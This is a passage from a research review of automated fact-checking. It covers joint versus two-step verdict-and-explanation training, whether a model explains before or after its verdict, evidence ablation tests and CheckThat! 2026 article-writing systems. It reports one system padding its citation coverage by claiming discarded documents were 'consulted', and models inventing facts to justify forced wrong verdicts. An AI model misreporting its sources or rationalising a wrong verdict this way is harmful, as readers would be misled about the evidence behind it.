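Direct joint training failed mainly on the rare labels. On AVeriTeC, its F1 was 15.4 for "not enough evidence" and zero for "conflicting evidence", which has only 195 training claims. One possible cause, as with the joint T5 model on CoS-E, is that the verdict is a tiny part of the text the model is trained to write. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), training answers average 1,294 characters with a rationale and 71 without. But this can't explain why joint training did more harm on AVeriTeC than on PUBHEALTH, because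 AVeriTeC's explanations are much shorter (22 words on average, against 76). A more likely reason is that AVeriTeC has a smaller training set, with about 3,100 claims compared with 9,800.

Better verdicts did not reliably bring better explanations. Yang and Rocha scored the explanations with automatic measures and no human raters. On AVeriTeC, the two-step model's explanations scored higher than the direct joint model's on every measure, with a ROUGE-1 of 29 against 27. On PUBHEALTH, the two models' explanations scored about the same, despite the 13-point difference in their verdict scores.

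### Sixty-four synthetic explanations

Many datasets have verdicts but no explanations, so Yang and Rocha tested whether the second step could work with very few explanations. They took 16 claims for each label, 64 in all, and had GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama 3 8B explain the true verdict. They then trained the verdict-only model on these explanations, and repeated the experiment with three random selections of claims.

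| Source of explanations in the second step | AVeriTeC, macro F1 | PUBHEALTH, macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo, 64 claims | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 64 claims | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, 64 claims | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| Dataset's own explanations, 64 claims | 65.6 | 65.7 |
| Dataset's own explanations, all claims | 69.4 | 72.3 |

On AVeriTeC, learning to explain from 64 examples barely lowered the model's verdict score, which had been 66.3 with verdict-only training. On PUBHEALTH, the results were five to eight points below those from training on the full dataset, though Yang and Rocha call them comparable, and seven to ten points below the verdict-only model. The largest drop was for "unproven" claims, where F1 fell from 60.5 to between 39 and 47. This may be because the examples were balanced across labels. A quarter of the 64 claims were unproven, compared with only about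 4% of the test claims, so the model may have learned to predict that label too often.

GPT-4 was the strongest teacher, but TIGERScore, an automatic error detector, found the most errors in explanations from the model that GPT-4 taught. Auto-J, an automatic judge of overall quality, gave the same explanations the highest ratings. They were nearly twice as long as those from the models with the other two teachers, and Yang and Rocha suspect that a three-billion-parameter model makes more mistakes when it writes at that length.

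### Newer models, with and without explanations

Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) got much more favourable results from direct joint training in *REFLEX*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and the newer Qwen-3-8B either on verdicts alone or on verdicts followed by human-written explanations. The RAW-FC dataset contains claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, and the LIAR-RAW dataset contains claims from PolitiFact. The scores are macro F1 over three labels.

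| Dataset and input | Model | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAW-FC, claim | LLaMA-2-7B | 26.4 | 60.6 |
| RAW-FC, claim | Qwen-3-8B | 41.7 | 58.4 |
| LIAR-RAW, claim | LLaMA-2-7B | 37.2 | 43.1 |
| LIAR-RAW, claim | Qwen-3-8B | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| AVeriTeC, claim and evidence | LLaMA-2-7B | 75.9 | 84.6 |
| AVeriTeC, claim and evidence | Qwen-3-8B | 85.5 | 88.0 |

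Training on explanations helped in all six comparisons. The models again gave their verdict before the explanation, so the training itself must have changed how they judge claims.

The 34-point gain on RAW-FC reflects a weak baseline more than the benefit of explanations. LLaMA-2 scored 35.6 before any fine-tuning, but training on verdicts alone lowered its score to below the 33 or so expected from random guessing among the dataset's three equally common labels. With only 1,612 training claims, a single word per claim may be too little to learn from.

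On RAW-FC and LIAR-RAW, the explanations in the training data also supplied information, because they contain many facts from the original fact-checks. Neither version of the model received any evidence. When Kong and colleagues gave the verdict-only version of Qwen-3 the evidence for RAW-FC, it scored 63.2, higher than the version trained on explanations without evidence. For LLaMA-2, explanations helped more than evidence did.

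The AVeriTeC rows are the fairest test because both versions received the evidence. The gain was 8.7 points for LLaMA-2 and 2.5 for Qwen-3, on the same dataset where T5-3B had lost 22. Kong and colleagues left out the "conflicting evidence" label, on which the joint T5 model had failed completely, but this explains little of the disagreement, because the joint T5 model still scores about 20 points below the verdict-only one when averaged over the other three labels. The larger models may be better at learning both tasks at once, and their prompts also included a definition of each label.

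The content of the explanations may account for only part of such gains. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations on qualities such as naturalness, and found that adding explanations to the ratings reduced the model's errors. They then replaced the explanations with random words, a control similar to one that the 2020 experiment on PolitiFact articles lacked.

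Random words drawn from the vocabulary of the real explanations, with common words appearing more often, still reduced the errors. Across seven test sets, they produced about 20% to 60% of the improvement that real explanations did. Words from a general dictionary helped much less consistently. Shah and colleagues think the random text acts as noise that keeps the model from overfitting. Their task was rating conversations, but a fact-checking study that compares verdicts alone with verdicts plus explanations would need the same control before crediting any improvement to the reasoning in the explanations.

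A model trained only on verdicts may lose the ability to explain them. *TLRD* (2026), a paper on predictions from tabular data, reports that models fine-tuned on labels often ignored a request to explain or gave a malformed answer. When the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B had to explain its decisions, its macro F1 on one dataset fell to 49.0, lower than before fine-tuning. So a model trained only to give verdicts is probably a poor choice for writing explanations as well, even if its verdicts are the most accurate.

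A model can sometimes learn to explain its labels without training on explanations from the domain where it will be used. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B on e-SNLI or e-FEVER and tested them on 19 other datasets, six of them for fact-checking. A small number of training examples worked about as well as the full datasets. Models with more accurate labels also tended to write better explanations, as judged by the automatic score that agreed best with human raters. All the models compared produce explanations, so the study doesn't measure whether explaining reduces accuracy.

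Explanations can also serve as input. In *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025), a language model writes one justification supporting the claim and another refuting it, and a smaller model learns to use both to predict the verdict. This raised macro F1 by up to 28.57% on LIAR-RAW and 44.26% on RAW-FC over the baselines, and removing either justification lowered the scores. Prompting language models to use the justifications without training them gave consistently poor results.

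## Justification before or after the verdict in current language models

When fact-checking researchers ask a language model for both a verdict and an explanation, they usually ask for the verdict first. Reversing the order takes only a small change to the prompt, but few experiments have compared the two orders using the same model and claims. In those that have, accuracy changed by less than three points, and not always in the same direction. Accuracy improves more when researchers train a small model to reason before it answers, or have a model argue both sides of a claim, but these methods change much more than the order.

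A model that writes from left to right can use its justification to reach a verdict only if it writes the justification first. But mistakes in the justification then carry over to the verdict, which is how Camburu and colleagues' explain-first model lost accuracy on natural language inference.

Let q be the share of claims for which the model writes a sound justification, a its accuracy after a sound one, b its accuracy after a flawed one, and d its accuracy when the verdict comes first. Explaining first produces more correct verdicts only if

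$$q\,a + (1-q)\,b > d$$

### GPT-4 on political statements

Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) made the earliest of these comparisons in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*. They asked GPT-4 to rate the truthfulness of PolitiFact statements from 0 to 100 without any evidence, and used 50 as the dividing line between false and true. One prompt asked for the score and then the reasoning. The other asked for a thorough analysis first and told the model not to begin with a number. They expected the model to write an explanation that matched its score if it gave the score first, and thought it might reach a better score if it analysed the statement first.

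The table shows accuracy on the LIAR dataset for two versions of GPT-4.

| GPT-4 version | Score only | Score, then explanation | Explanation, then score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0314 | 64.9% | Not reported | 68.4% |
| 0613 | Not reported | 62.9% | 64.9% |

Only the 0613 row compares the two orders. Explaining first scored 2.0 points higher, a difference of about 25 of the 1,267 test statements. If the two prompts led to different results on a fifth of the statements, chance alone would typically produce a gap about two-thirds as large. The request for a thorough analysis may also have helped, regardless of its position.

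In the 0314 row, explaining first gains 3.5 points over not explaining at all. However, the score-only prompt reached 68.2% once Pelrine and colleagues moved the dividing line from 50 to 71, the value that worked best on the validation data. GPT-4 had been rating too many statements as true, and writing an analysis first may have corrected this bias without otherwise improving the model's judgement.

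One of the researchers also read 100 of the explanations. Of the 80 that came with a correct verdict, 76 seemed reasonable, but so did 13 of the 20 that came with a wrong one. Some of the wrong verdicts were nearly right, with a score close to 50 for a statement that PolitiFact also considered mixed. Even so, readers could not have relied on wrong verdicts to come with weak explanations.

### Both orders on AVeriTeC

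In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) tested three models with about eight billion parameters each on claims from AVeriTeC's development set. The models received each claim with its human-written questions and answers as evidence, and returned a verdict (supported or refuted) and a short justification.

| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
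| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode on | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

The paper reports 500 claims, but that is the whole AVeriTeC development set, including claims with the two verdicts other than supported and refuted. About 427 claims are supported or refuted, based on the label shares that Schlichtkrull and colleagues report, and Devasier's accuracy figures for each label fit that number. With 427 claims, the standard error is about 1.6 points for an accuracy near 88% and 2.2 points for one near 70%. With 500 claims, it would be only slightly smaller.

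Testing both orders on the same claims makes the comparison somewhat more precise. If the order changed whether the verdict was correct for 15% of the claims, chance would typically produce a gap of about eight correct verdicts between the orders, or 1.9 points. The gaps in the table are about 12 claims for LLaMA, six for Qwen3 and 12 for LLaDA. None is clearly larger than chance would produce, and each score comes from a single run.

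Two of the models are also poorly suited to testing the effect of order. In thinking mode, Qwen3 reasons before its final answer, so its verdict follows some reasoning in both conditions. LLaDA doesn't write from left to right. The remaining model, LLaMA, had an accuracy close to the 71% it would score by always answering "refuted".

### Where the verdict comes in a diffusion model

LLaDA is a masked diffusion model. It starts with an answer of fixed length, here 64 blank positions. At each step the network reads the prompt and all 64 positions and estimates which token belongs in each blank. The decoder fills in the single token with the highest probability, and the network runs again with that token in place. The answer is complete after 64 steps, and its last word may be one of the first to appear.

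A prompt that asks for the justification first therefore controls only where the verdict appears in the text. Devasier tracked the generation steps and found that LLaDA filled in its verdict within the first few, whichever order the prompt requested, so both of its runs were in effect predict-then-explain.

Devasier stopped the decoder from filling in the verdict until it had generated a fixed share of the other tokens, so that the justification would also come first in time.

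| Share of tokens written before the verdict | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

Delaying the verdict until a quarter of the tokens had been generated made no difference to accuracy, probably because most of those tokens were brackets and field names. With longer delays, accuracy fell steadily. The longest delay produced about 61 fewer correct verdicts, a drop far larger than chance could explain. Devasier found that LLaDA had often reached the correct verdict early and then reversed it as the justification grew, and calls this "refinement drift".

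Errors in the justification are one possible cause, but always answering "refuted" would also score almost exactly 71.9%. The delay may have pushed LLaDA towards that default answer, but the paper doesn't break these results down by label, so this can't be checked. The delay also forced the decoder to leave its most confident token until late, and the model may work badly in that order. LLaMA and Qwen3 each lost no more than 1.5 points when they wrote their entire justification before the verdict. LLaDA's result is therefore weak evidence against explaining first in ordinary language models.

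The 64-token limit also matters, because formatting leaves only about 48 tokens for the justification, or one or two sentences. Devasier kept justifications short because longer ones often stated the verdict, which would have made it impossible to tell when the model decided. But 48 tokens are too few to work through several pieces of evidence, which is where explaining first would be most likely to help.

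### Wrong verdicts and corrupted justifications

LLaDA can fill in any part of an answer around fixed text, so Devasier could also test how the verdict and the justification affect each other. In one test, Devasier fixed the wrong verdict for every claim, had LLaDA write the justification, and used another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to classify the results. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the wrong verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, the justification supported the wrong verdict through faulty logic (37%), invented facts (13%) or some other error (6%).

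One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett became a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date. When forced to refute the claim, LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and that the confirmation took place on September 26.

In the reverse test, LLaDA received these corrupted justifications and filled in only the verdict. Devasier masked words such as "true" and "refuted" so that the model couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when the model received AVeriTeC's human justifications.

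These figures show that the justification can change the verdict, but they probably overstate how much. With corrupted justifications, LLaDA was right on 73.4% of refuted claims and 17.2% of supported ones, which means it answered "refuted" for most claims of both kinds. If it had followed the corrupted text closely, it would have answered "supported" for many more of the false claims. Devasier suggests that refuting texts still contain telling words such as "hoax" after masking, while supporting texts lose most of their signal, and that the model then defaults to assuming that fact-checked claims tend to be false.

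The 97.1% is flattering for a different reason: human justifications tend to leak the verdict, even without the label words.

With a = 0.971, b = 0.573 and d = 0.862, the inequality above gives a rough threshold of q > 0.73. LLaDA would need to write a justification as good as a human's for almost three claims in four for explaining first to break even. The real threshold is likely to be lower, because ordinary mistakes probably do less damage than justifications written for a wrong verdict.

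### Arguing both sides before the verdict

When a model writes a single justification before its verdict, the first sentence usually already favors one side. *Entailed Opinion Matters* avoids this by having a language model sort the evidence sentences into supporting and refuting ones, then turn each group into a short justification. A classifier, RoBERTa or XLNet, gives the verdict after reading only the claim and the two justifications, so this is a strict explain-then-predict pipeline. Hase and colleagues used a similar design, in which a model explained every possible label before choosing one.

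The table shows macro F1 with Llama as the writer, averaged over three seeds. The classifier is XLNet for LIAR-RAW, which has six labels, and RoBERTa for RAW-FC, which has three.

| What the classifier reads | LIAR-RAW | RAW-FC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Llama's general reading of the claim and evidence | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Claim and refuting justification | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Claim and supporting justification | 0.49 | 0.80 |
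| Claim and both justifications | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The best earlier systems scored 0.42 and 0.61. Comparing the second row with the last is more useful, because both use the same writer, classifier and evidence. A general reading by Llama barely improved the classifier's score, while two opposing arguments nearly doubled it.

The supporting justification alone produced most of the gain, though, bringing the scores to 0.49 and 0.80 without the opposing side. One possible reason is that a model asked to support a false claim has little to work with, so its text may be vague or hedged in ways that a classifier can learn to recognise. If so, the classifier is responding to how well the model argued rather than following the argument.

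This would also fit the poor results without training. When Llama itself chose verdicts for RAW-FC from the two justifications, its macro F1 was 0.35, compared with 0.54 from the raw evidence. The other four language models also did worse with the justifications. A model that hasn't been trained on labelled examples seems to have trouble weighing two competent cases for opposite verdicts.

The results also depend heavily on which model writes the justifications. When Gemma wrote them, RoBERTa scored 0.49 on RAW-FC, hardly better than with the claim alone. RAW-FC has only 200 test claims, but these differences are much too large to be noise.

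If the evidence contains nothing for one side, the language model writes that side's justification from memory, so a reader may see an unsourced justification. The researchers scored the justifications by their similarity to reference explanations and by language models' ratings, neither of which shows whether a reader would notice the missing source.

### Whether the verdict depends on the evidence

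A justification can come before the verdict and cite the right sentence without affecting the verdict, if the model memorised the answer during training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four further rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer "not enough info".

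Let a₀ be the model's accuracy with all the sentences, and a₁ the share of claims for which it still gives the original correct verdict after the first deletion. The group calls the relative drop immediate sensitivity:

$$IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct verdict on 83.1% of FEVER claims. When the sentences it had cited were removed, it kept the correct verdict on 46.7% of all claims. Its sensitivity, the share of correct verdicts that changed, was therefore 1 − 46.7/83.1 = 0.44, where 1 is ideal.

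| Model on FEVER | Initial accuracy | Drop after one deletion | Drop after four deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 55% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.2% | 11% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 95.7% | 99% | 100% |

Standard fine-tuning made Llama much more accurate and much less dependent on the evidence. After four rounds of deletions, the fine-tuned model still gave its original verdict for about 86% of the claims. In 2021, Atanasova's group similarly found that their joint model kept its verdict for most FEVER claims without the sentence it had selected.

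REAL, the group's own training method, trains the model on every claim twice. The model first learns to give the correct verdict and its evidence from the full list of sentences, then to answer "not enough info" and cite no evidence when the evidence sentences are removed. On FEVER, this made the verdict depend almost completely on the cited sentences and lowered accuracy by half a point.

The contrast between the last two rows is partly a result of the set-up. Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's "not enough info" claims, so the model with standard fine-tuning had no training examples with that answer and was unlikely to give it. REAL trains on the same kind of deletion that the test uses. A model fine-tuned on ordinary claims with all three labels would have been a fairer baseline.

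As in the test by Atanasova's group, a second sentence may still justify the verdict after one deletion. This becomes a less plausible explanation for an unchanged verdict with each round of deletion, yet the untrained Llama still kept about a third of its correct verdicts after four rounds.

On other datasets, the dependence sometimes reduced accuracy more. For climate claims, accuracy was 84.5% with standard fine-tuning and 74.9% with REAL. All the test claims were supported or refuted, so a cautious "not enough info" always counted as wrong. Some of the roughly ten-point gap may also come from verdicts that the standard model gave from memory. Whether losing those verdicts matters depends on the system's purpose, because a fact-checker that shows its sources needs verdicts that follow from them.

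### Training a small model to reason first

The largest reported benefit from reasoning before the verdict is in *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to write a short rationale before saying whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training rationales, and they kept the 24,100 examples on which its verdict matched the correct label. They trained a second model on the same examples without the rationales.

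The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50. LLMAggreFact combines nine datasets of claims and documents.

| Model | Reasons first? | LLMAggreFact | SciFact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | No | 55.7 | Not reported |
| Gemma 3 1B, prompted to reason | Yes | 51.4 | Not reported |
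| Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned on verdicts | No | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| ThinknCheck | Yes | 78.1 | 64.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | No | 77.4 | 50.0 |

Asking the untrained model to reason made it perform worse, as the inequality predicts for a model whose justifications are mostly poor. Reasoning helped once the model was trained on good rationales, and it then scored 20.6 points higher than a model trained on verdicts alone.

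That lead is hard to trust because the verdict-only model is suspiciously weak. Fine-tuning on 24,100 labels improved it by less than two points, while AlignScore, a specialised model a third of its size, scored 70.4 without any reasoning. On SciFact, the verdict-only model scored 21.7, far below the 50 it would have scored by giving the same answer every time. It must have got most answers backwards or failed to give valid ones, and a lack of reasoning doesn't explain either. Rao and colleagues may have lowered its scores further by sampling answers according to their probabilities instead of taking the most likely one.

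ThinknCheck also learned from GPT-4o-mini's analysis of each document, whereas the other model learned from one word per example. A third model trained on irrelevant text followed by the verdict, like Shah and colleagues' random-word control, would have shown how much the rationales' content contributed.

When Rao and colleagues sorted ThinknCheck's answers by the length of the rationale, those with medium-length rationales were the most accurate. Very short rationales tended to accompany claims that the model wrongly accepted because they shared wording with the document, and very long ones tended to accompany claims that it wrongly rejected. The group points out that harder claims also lead to longer rationales, so shortening the rationales wouldn't necessarily improve accuracy.

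On claims based on school maths problems, where working step by step should help most, ThinknCheck scored 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it to write rationales about whether a text supports a claim hadn't taught it arithmetic. The group also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the correct format and verdict. When they applied this to the model already trained on rationales, its LLMAggreFact score fell from 78.1 to 74.2 because it began to accept claims that merely repeated the document's phrases.

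### Reasoning models and their standard counterparts

Large models trained to reason at length before answering show much smaller gains. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models and standard ones on 6,137 PolitiFact claims, using PolitiFact's six labels and giving the models no evidence. They compared OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Macro F1 rose by an average of 0.06 where reasoning helped, but fell by 0.03 for Gemini.

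Reasoning can't supply facts a model lacks, so it is unsurprising that it had only a small effect without evidence. When DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, macro F1 rose to as much as 0.90, from between 0.1 and 0.3 for the standard models. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search placed the right summary among the first six for 98% of claims, so the models mostly had to find that summary and copy its label.

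Pelrine and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test in 2023, giving GPT-4 the PolitiFact article with the final verdict removed. On a set of newer claims, the article raised the 0314 version's macro F1 from 60.5 to 78.7. Having the model explain before giving its verdict, without the article, raised it only to 65.5.

In the 2026 benchmark by Lin and colleagues, the gap between reasoning and standard models depends heavily on which models are compared. Each claim requires several pieces of evidence, which the model has to search for itself. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right on 65.0% of claims, 14 points more than the standard model GPT-4o but less than one point more than GPT-4.1, another standard model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 55.1%, and the standard model DeepSeek-V3 scored 55.8%. Each model checked only 200 to 245 claims, so gaps of a few points could easily be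 due to chance.

The justifications differed more than the verdicts did. Four language models judged pairs of justifications, and their choices gave R1 a soundness rating of 1,132 and V3 a rating of 939. On the scale Lin and colleagues use, this 193-point gap means the judges would prefer R1's justification about 75% of the time, even though its verdicts were no more accurate. In a check on 100 comparisons from the benchmark, the judges' joint vote agreed with human experts 75% of the time.

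## Explaining only after the verdict is fixed

A designer who doesn't want the explanation to affect the verdict can use separate components to produce them. Some systems give the verdict to the component that writes the explanation (the explainer), and others don't.

### Separate models for PUBHEALTH

Kotonya and Toni, who created PUBHEALTH, also built a system for it in which the explainer never receives the verdict. A sentence-comparison model ranks each article's sentences by similarity to the claim. A classifier then predicts the verdict from the claim and the top five sentences. The explainer, a BERT-based summariser already trained to summarise news, uses the claim and all of the article's sentences.

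| Verdict model | Reads | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Whole article | 56.5 | 55.4% |
| BERT | Five sentences | 63.9 | 66.0% |
| BioBERT 1.1 | Five sentences | 67.5 | 68.9% |
| SciBERT | Five sentences | 70.5 | 69.7% |

Choosing five sentences added 7.4 points to BERT's macro F1, and switching to SciBERT, a version trained on scientific papers, added another 6.6. These F1 scores are all within 0.6 points of the values from the less common macro F1 formula, which combines average precision with average recall. If Kotonya and Toni used that formula, their scores aren't directly comparable with those of later systems.

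An explainer trained on the health claims in PUBHEALTH scored 13.5 on ROUGE-2, while one trained on the same number of items from the same websites about other subjects scored 12.4. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored 10.2.

The explanations could still be poor. One false claim was that under Obamacare, Medicare covers hospital care for patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care doctor admits them. The explainer trained on other subjects generated the correct explanation that nothing in the law requires this. The one trained on health claims generated text about an irrelevant deductible, along with the sentence "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage."

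### Measuring coherence

Kotonya and Toni didn't think ROUGE gave a complete picture of quality, so they defined three kinds of coherence. For a claim C and an explanation with sentences e₁ to e_N, where ⊨ means "entails", they are

$$\text{strong global: } \forall i,\; e_i \models C \qquad \text{weak global: } \forall i,\; e_i \not\models \neg C \qquad \text{local: } \forall i,j,\; e_i \not\models \neg e_j$$

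In words, every sentence entails the claim, no sentence contradicts the claim, and no two sentences contradict each other.

The two global measures suit true claims better than false ones, because a good explanation of a false claim has to contradict it. Kotonya and Toni therefore count such a contradiction as neutral when the claim is labelled "false". A refutation can then satisfy the weak measure but not the strong one, because a neutral sentence doesn't entail the claim.

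Five annotators evaluated explanations of 25 claims, and sentence-inference models evaluated the whole test set. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed, first for the annotators and then for a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI.

| Explanation written by | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journalists | 76.8 / 2.7 | 98.4 / 87.5 | 65.6 / 54.8 |
| Explainer trained on other subjects | 53.6 / 0.7 | 88.8 / 84.6 | 58.1 / 50.2 |
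| Explainer trained on health claims | 60.4 / 2.5 | 76.8 / 84.0 | 59.3 / 62.4 |

The strong global scores differ so much partly because the annotators answered a looser question, about whether the explanation was relevant to the claim. On the other two measures, the inference models hardly separate good explanations from bad ones, although their averages are similar to the annotators' and Kotonya and Toni consider them reliable substitutes for people. On weak global coherence, the annotators scored the journalists' explanations 21.6 points higher than those of the explainer trained on health claims. The gap was 3.5 points with RoBERTa, and with the other two inference models the journalists scored slightly lower than the explainer.

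None of the three measures uses the classifier's verdict, so the system could label a false claim "true" and generate a coherent refutation of it without lowering its scores. Kotonya and Toni left agreement between the verdict and the explanation to future work.

### From finished fact-checks to retrieved evidence

Russo and colleagues studied only the explainer. It receives the claim and a fact-checking article but no label, although the journalist who wrote the article had already reached a verdict. Most articles are too long for the language models they used, so they first select sentences and then have a model rewrite them. They tested 960 combinations of settings on their cleaned PolitiFact data and on 1,838 claims from the British site Full Fact.

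The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores for the selection methods alone and for Pegasus, a summarisation model, when it rewrites the sentences most similar to the claim.

| Method | PolitiFact | Full Fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening of the article | 34.7 / 12.0 | 25.8 / 8.2 |
| Sentences most central to the article | 37.3 / 12.0 | 26.7 / 8.3 |
| Sentences most similar to the claim | 39.3 / 15.8 | 30.0 / 11.4 |
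| Pegasus, not fine-tuned | 26.7 / 9.7 | 28.1 / 9.4 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned | 46.3 / 23.8 | 31.9 / 11.3 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned and given the claim | 47.6 / 26.1 | 35.5 / 13.8 |

Giving Pegasus the claim raised its scores on both datasets. Copying may explain some of the gain on PolitiFact, whose summaries repeat so much of the claim that copying it earns a higher ROUGE score. But it can't be the whole reason, because the ROUGE-1 gain was larger on Full Fact (3.6 points against 1.3), where explanations repeat much less of the claim.

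Rewriting can also add the main point when copied sentences leave it out. One claim was that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths and a million injuries in the UK. The selected sentences repeated the claim and confirmed that the regulator had received just over 1,470 reports of deaths following vaccination, which made the claim look true. In Pegasus's rewrite, the figure was technically correct, but a death reported after a vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it.

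The rewriting models sometimes added "we rate this statement as false" to an explanation of a true claim, because that sentence is common in the PolitiFact training data. A model given the verdict as input would probably make this error less often.

JustiLM (Zeng and Gao, 2024) writes justifications from retrieved evidence and uses the fact-checking article only as an additional training signal, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026). This is a more realistic task than summarising a finished fact-check. Zeng and Gao also built a benchmark, ExClaim, using the concluding paragraphs of fact-checking articles as reference justifications.

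### Writing an article for a known verdict

Other systems give the explainer the verdict as input. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a shared task in which systems receive a claim, its verdict and a set of evidence documents, and write a full fact-checking article with citations. The verdict comes from professional fact-checkers, so no model predicts it.

Truong and Tian's entry came third of nine. It works in four steps.

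1. It discards documents that are shorter than the claim or too dissimilar to it.
2. It groups the remaining documents by topic and selects up to about ten sentences from each group, with at least one from every source.
3. It gives Llama 3.1 8B the claim, the person who made it, the fact-checkers' rating and the selected sentences, and asks for an article.
4. It repairs badly formatted citations with fixed rules.

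Truong and Tian call the third step "verdict anchoring". The verdict is one line of the prompt, and no later step checks whether the article is consistent with that verdict.

*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats the verdict as a strong prior but not as settled. A planning step lists any conflicts between the evidence and the verdict, and the prompt for the writing step says to explain them rather than rationalise the verdict. Another model then checks whether the cited sources entail each sentence, and adds or removes citations.

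The organisers scored the articles on four measures. Entailment measures how far the article and the professionals' article imply each other. Citation recall is the share of cited sentences that the sources support, and citation precision also requires every cited source to be necessary. Coverage is the share of the supplied sources that the article cites. The table shows scores on 1,158 test claims.

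| System | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official baseline (GPT-5-mini) | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |
| Truong and Tian | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| Hasan and colleagues | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |

Nearly all of Truong and Tian's lead comes from coverage. Without it, their mean would be 0.270, compared with 0.254 for the baseline and 0.307 for Hasan and colleagues. The high coverage is partly artificial, because the system adds a sentence to the article listing the discarded documents as sources it "consulted" but that "could not be accessed", and the scorer counts them as cited. Some of them may have been readable, since the system also discards documents whose opening doesn't resemble the claim. Truong and Tian say they added this sentence to improve the scores.

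The baseline also receives the verdict, so the table can't show what the verdict contributes. To measure that, Truong and Tian compared two prompts on 200 development claims.

| Prompt | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.298 | 0.051 | 0.138 | 0.765 |
| With the verdict | 0.311 | 0.210 | 0.304 | 0.894 |

Truong and Tian suggest that a model that knows the conclusion can devote more of its capacity to citing sources correctly. But the prompts may also have differed in other ways. They describe the first prompt only as "plain", and if its instructions about citation format were weaker, that alone could explain the jump in precision. They had expected that providing the verdict would improve entailment, but entailment rose by only 0.013.

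Having the verdict in advance doesn't seem to be enough for a system to argue for it. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) introduced QRAFT, a system in which language models plan, write and edit an article. QRAFT outscored JustiLM on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers preferred human-written articles. QRAFT sometimes failed to use the evidence to build an argument that explained the verdict.

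### When the verdict is wrong

Neither CheckThat! paper reports testing explanations for wrong verdicts. The task supplies the professionals' ratings, but in a fully automatic system the verdict would come from a model that is often wrong. The closest evidence comes from Devasier, where the model's explanations supported a forced wrong verdict in 56% of cases and contradicted it in the other 44%.

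The prompt probably affects how often a model defends a wrong verdict. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) gives its models the claim, the verdict and the evidence, and asks for reasoning that leads to a "label-consistent conclusion". If the label is wrong, a model that follows this instruction has to defend it. Hasan and colleagues' instruction to report conflicts is safer in principle, but we can't tell from their scores whether it works. Their entailment score is lower than the baseline's, but this may be because their articles have 250 to 450 words, while the professionals' average 2,105.

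The researchers could easily test this directly by swapping the verdicts of some test claims, then counting how many articles report a conflict when the verdict is wrong and how many do so when it is correct.

### What the design gains and gives up

The main advantage of explaining afterwards is that the explainer can't make the verdicts less accurate. This matters most for small models. T5-3B lost 15 to 22 points of macro F1 when Yang and Rocha trained it on verdicts and explanations together from the start. Designers can also replace the verdict model or the explainer without retraining the other, or use different models for different inputs. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite a system that handles text with one model and images with another.

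The agreement between verdict and explanation is less clearly a benefit, because a contradiction can warn the reader that something is wrong.

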